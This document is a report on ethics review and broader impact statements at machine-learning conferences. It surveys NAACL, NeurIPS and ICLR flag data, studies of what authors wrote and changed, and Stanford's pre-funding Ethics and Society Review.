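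### Ethics review at other conferences

Researchers in natural language processing had begun ethics review before the Comment recommended it for more applied subfields. Their main professional society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2021, its North American chapter's conference, NAACL, gave authors extra space for an optional ethics section and published guidance a month before the deadline. Reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8%, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year.

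NAACL dealt with unexplained flags more simply than NeurIPS did. The two chairs of its ethics committee first went through the flagged papers and asked reviewers who had given no reason to add one or remove the flag. This cut the number of flagged papers across three tracks from 156 to 113. At NeurIPS a year later, reviewers submitted more than 112 main-track flags without any explanation, on a form that had no space for one.

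NAACL's committee had 38 reviewers from 22 countries, and nobody reviewed a paper by authors from their own country. The chairs made recommendations only on the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance. They recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. NeurIPS 2021 set conditions for eight papers and rejected one, out of roughly 43 flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to publish. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because NAACL's are recommendations and its chairs had already removed the weakest flags. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that whether authors had to change a paper depended a good deal on the conference.

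The Comment's account of computer vision is more open to question. It stated that the field's top conferences had not started any review of this kind, but a year earlier Bengio and colleagues had listed CVPR, one of the largest of them, among the conferences that had "taken steps to establish ethical expectations", and gave ethics review as one such step. They did not say which conference had taken which step, so CVPR had done something about ethics, but it may have been guidelines without a separate review.

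Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford also set up ethics reviews of their own research projects and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason, according to the 2022 NeurIPS ethics chairs. These reviews can come early enough to change a project.

Any conference that copies the NeurIPS model now needs many ethics reviewers. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. If its reviewers flagged papers at the 2024 NeurIPS rate, they would refer about 1,070 for ethics review. At two ethics reviews per paper, that would add more than 2,000 reviews.

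### Experiments and coordination

NeurIPS has kept experimenting. In 2024 it tested how useful a large language model would be in helping authors complete the paper checklist. For 2026 its organisers planned a trial in which each reviewer could use a language model on some papers but not on others. They also began requiring dataset submissions to include "Responsible AI" fields, intended to make datasets more transparent and encourage responsible use (NeurIPS, 2026).

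These trials are only loosely related to what the Comment recommended. The checklist covers reproducibility as well as ethics, and an assistant that authors find useful may do nothing to reduce harm. The 2026 trial is about review quality in general. NeurIPS can clearly run controlled experiments on peer review, but the best evidence on its ethics flags is a by-product of an experiment on acceptance decisions. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 report on ethics review repeats the comparison, although the forms and guidance had changed since that experiment. NeurIPS could test whether the changes had helped by giving a few hundred papers to a second set of reviewers, who would decide only whether to flag them.

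Coordination between organisers has gone furthest within single societies. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* instructs a conference's ethics chairs to consult their predecessors and to agree a shared policy with the ethics chairs of ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing system. The two groups also share lists of reviewers, and each conference aims for at least 150 reviewers. This coordination addresses the security researchers' complaint about rules that change every year. NeurIPS held an open discussion of its ethics review at the 2022 conference, two weeks before the Comment came out. ACL's coordination and the NeurIPS discussion are both much narrower than the regular international meetings the Comment proposed.

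To address misconduct, NeurIPS has also proposed sharing data with "Sister Organizations" in related fields (*Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews*, 2024). For ethics review, organisers could start by exchanging anonymised descriptions of difficult cases and the reasons for each decision, which would be less sensitive than sharing the names of authors or papers. A chair facing a voice-conversion paper could then see how others had handled one.

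## Do impact statements and ethics reviews change the research?

If a reviewer worries that fraudsters will use a new method for copying voices, the authors might change only what they write, by adding a paragraph about telephone fraud. The concern might also change what gets published, if the authors keep the code private or the conference rejects the paper. Or it might change what the authors study or build, if they develop a detector for copied voices or drop the project. Researchers have examined the effect on writing in some detail. They know less about the effect on publication, and least about the effect on the research itself, where a change would do most to prevent downstream harm.

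### What authors wrote in 2020

Most studies of how researchers write impact statements concern NeurIPS 2020, the one year in which the conference required a broader impact statement. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers anonymously about how they had approached the task, reaching them through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people answered, 74% of whom had submitted a paper. About 84% of these submitters wrote the statement with no help beyond their co-authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but some supporters of the rule said the thinking it prompted was the most valuable part. Anyone could answer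 the survey, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether the respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read the impact statements in 35 accepted papers that had been posted online before the conference. They listed themes but did not count how often each appeared. Some authors understood "harm" as anything that might hinder deployment of the technology, and others left the ethics to later engineers and users. Boyarskaya and colleagues responded that a general method can be put to uses far from its original one. For example, developers first built sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent. They also found authors who had considered less obvious victims,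 such as online workers who could lose the income they earn by labelling data.

In a larger study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted passages into themes, stopping when further statements added little new. Efficiency was the most common impact they counted, appearing in 30% of statements, though often without an explanation of how society would gain from it. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. About a fifth of the statements recommended ways to make the use of AI safer or more effective. Some authors described only benefits or added a short caveat at the end, for example that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses.

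*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 185 papers (10%), the authors effectively opted out, mostly by writing that the requirement did not apply to them. The opt-out rate was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the questions such statements cover. Statements in computer vision papers averaged only 166 words, although the methods in that field are often close to practical use.

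Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement, and of "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". They acknowledge that this measure is crude. An author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit, even if the word "positive" doesn't appear.

None of these studies could show what researchers would have written without the rule. Nanayakkara and colleagues pointed to earlier work by Abeba Birhane and others, who had found that influential machine-learning papers very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society, but that work covered different papers. NeurIPS provided a better test when it made the statement optional the following year.

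### What happened when the statement became optional

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted NeurIPS 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 33%, whereas 90% of the 2020 papers had at least attempted one. Their search could have missed discussions that used other words. They read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussions, but a sample this small could easily contain none even if the search had missed a fifth of all discussions. Even then, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have discussed their impact on society.

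The rule therefore had a large effect on what authors wrote, but much of that effect disappeared within a year, even though NeurIPS now offered more guidance. The 2025 study of AI music papers, a field where statements are optional at best, also found that authors underused them. These results cast doubt on the metric Srikumar and colleagues suggested, whether papers become more explicit about downsides. That metric would have fallen steeply between 2020 and 2021, although nobody has shown that researchers became less careful in their work.

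Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, but 36% of the discussions covered positive ones, some of them exclusively. In 14%, authors warned of malicious users, often with the same few examples, such as deepfakes and surveillance. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 26 cases (11%) and had carried one out in only five (2%). In one of the five, a team worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered an algorithm that required much less computation. Most teams would want such an algorithm anyway, so even this case is weak evidence that thinking about harm changed the research.

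### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers can press authors who would otherwise only have a blank section of a template to fill in. Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. The papers included every accepted paper that went through ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public.

The reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing something in only six. In about half of the reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce the harm. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

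Replacing a dataset means running experiments again, so this was a promise to change the research and not just the paper. But the conference checked whether authors had followed a recommendation only when acceptance depended on it. According to Prunkl and colleagues, it also accepted seven papers in 2020 on the condition that their authors revise the impact sections or remove problematic datasets. Conferences can change what they publish by setting such conditions, but they have done so for only a handful of papers a year. They also have no say over a rejected paper, which its authors can submit elsewhere.

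### What happened to flagged papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues followed such papers from one submission to the next. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions between 2021 and 2026, they found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

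Authors often change a paper's title, abstract and list of co-authors before they resubmit it. Nishi and colleagues therefore searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This gave 601 likely matches. They read both papers in each pair and kept the 446 pairs they were confident came from the same project.

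For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted changes to consent, oversight, access or release as procedural, and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as methodological. For example, if a reviewer had objected that a dataset exposed people's names, adding a paragraph about privacy would count as a change of wording, but deleting the names would count as a change to the research.

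| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 76 papers, or 17%, the authors had changed a procedure or a method. Some had added safety evaluations or obtained consent, and others had removed identifying details or restricted access to their data. The four coders met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. That omission matters because the categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a new version mentions IRB approval, the authors may have sought it after the flag, or they may have already had it and forgotten to say so.

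Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen for variety, to find out why authors had or had not made changes. Eleven seemed to show a change in the research, eight showed none, and in six the authors had already been following the practice in question. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer had given the paper a higher score than the others had, so the ethical problem was probably not why the paper was rejected.

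They also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One said the revisions had mostly meant adding tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third described review as "an editorial process", but that author's team had cut an aspect of the work that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Those changes went well beyond editing, which suggests that authors can understate as well as overstate how much they changed.

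### How much weight can the 17% carry?

The figure leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, about 640 of the 2,498. Their authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers because they had a good chance of acceptance. If flags change research at all, they probably do so in these papers.

It also leaves out projects that authors gave up, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They could not trace 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers to a later version. Most probably disappeared for ordinary reasons, such as weak results or a student leaving. But if authors stopped just one in twenty because of a flag, that would be about 70 projects, nearly as many as the 76 in which Nishi and colleagues found a change.

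Some of the flags must also have been mistaken, and the right response to a mistaken flag is often to change nothing. Among flagged papers that two specialists reviewed at NeurIPS 2021, both found no ethical issue in about a third. If the same were true of the 446 papers, only about 300 would have had a real problem, and the share with a relevant change could be as high as 26%. Many of the 153 authors who changed only the wording may also have done what the reviewer wanted, if ICLR reviewers mostly asked for more discussion, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers did.

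All of this suggests that flags may have more effect than the figure implies. But they may also have less, because researchers revise rejected papers for many reasons. A team might have added a safety evaluation because another reviewer wanted more experiments or because a rival paper had one. Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers. One should be fairly easy to assemble, because flags depend so heavily on who reviews a paper that many unflagged submissions must closely resemble flagged ones. If 12% of those also gained a relevant safeguard between versions, the flags would account for only about five of the 17 percentage points.

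The 17% figure is therefore useful for describing rejected papers that were resubmitted, but it is a poor estimate of the overall effect of ethics flags. The finding about dropped concessions seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing why anyone changed a method. If an author agrees to a safeguard in a reply to reviewers and then omits it from the next version, this shows that the agreement depended on the reviewers' power.

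Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors who resubmit a flagged paper should confidentially tell the new conference what kind of concern the reviewer raised, and whether they changed the research or disputed the point. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review or its scores, or learn where the paper had been rejected.

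The right to dispute a flag matters because a mistaken one would otherwise follow a paper from conference to conference. Getting authors to disclose flags honestly is harder, since disclosure brings extra scrutiny that they may avoid by keeping quiet. Organisers could check a paper's history at ICLR, where reviews are public, but NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. The conferences would have to share records privately for the rule to work.

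### Reviewing a project before it starts

An ethics flag, even if perfectly enforced, comes after the experiments are done. Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission, before authors have collected their data. Stanford University has tried something similar since 2020, with research grants instead of conference papers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and run the university's Ethics and Society Review, describe it in *ESR* (2021) and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme cannot receive the money until they have completed the review.

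Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries, set out principles for reducing those risks, and say how they will apply them. Bernstein and colleagues added the part about reducing risks after early applicants had named possible harms and then argued that these were unlikely, much as many NeurIPS authors did.

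The funder first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ones it wants to support to a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panel members read each proposal, and the whole panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. Researchers with low-risk projects receive comments and can go ahead. The others must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding. The funder makes the final decision.

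One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whose data the team would use. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, testing them with diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity throughout. A conference reviewer raising the same points two years later could have asked for little more than a paragraph on limitations.

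However, early review does not always change a project's design. Another team planned to measure stress at work with sensors, and mentioned oppressive employers in its statement but proposed no specific protection against them. After a meeting and a written exchange, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although the promise was largely about what the researchers would write.

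In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller grants and heard back from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

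This figure is much more encouraging than 17%, but the two measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in papers, while the Stanford figure is based on what researchers told the people who ran the scheme. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to a passing thought. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which accounts for the small sample but not for the possibility that satisfied researchers were more likely to reply. If the review had influenced none of the projects whose researchers did not reply, the share would fall to about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues add that they had no record of researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

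The scheme has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, and the review's staff wrote to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, that the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals and over 250 researchers. They had identified a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel thought their safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for more help, which led the review's staff to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

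The letter gives no figures on how many projects changed, and the university's page reports only the first-year survey. The main argument for early review is therefore still that it is easier to choose a different dataset before collecting one than after training a model on it. However, Boyarskaya and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982, that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it is difficult. A panel that reads a plan will miss dangers that appear only in the results, such as an unexpected ability in a trained model. Review at publication can still catch some of these, so early review is better as an addition than as a replacement.

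The review also has to be tied to something researchers want. A grant works for university teams, but 39% of the NeurIPS 2020 papers had at least one author from a company, and companies never seek outside money for many of their projects. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to the allocation of interns or permanent posts.

Stanford could learn more about its scheme without another survey. Its staff already record the safeguards that researchers promise in each proposal, and many of the early projects should have produced papers by now. Stanford could compare the recorded safeguards with the papers, as Nishi and colleagues compared reviews with resubmissions, and count how many the researchers put in place.
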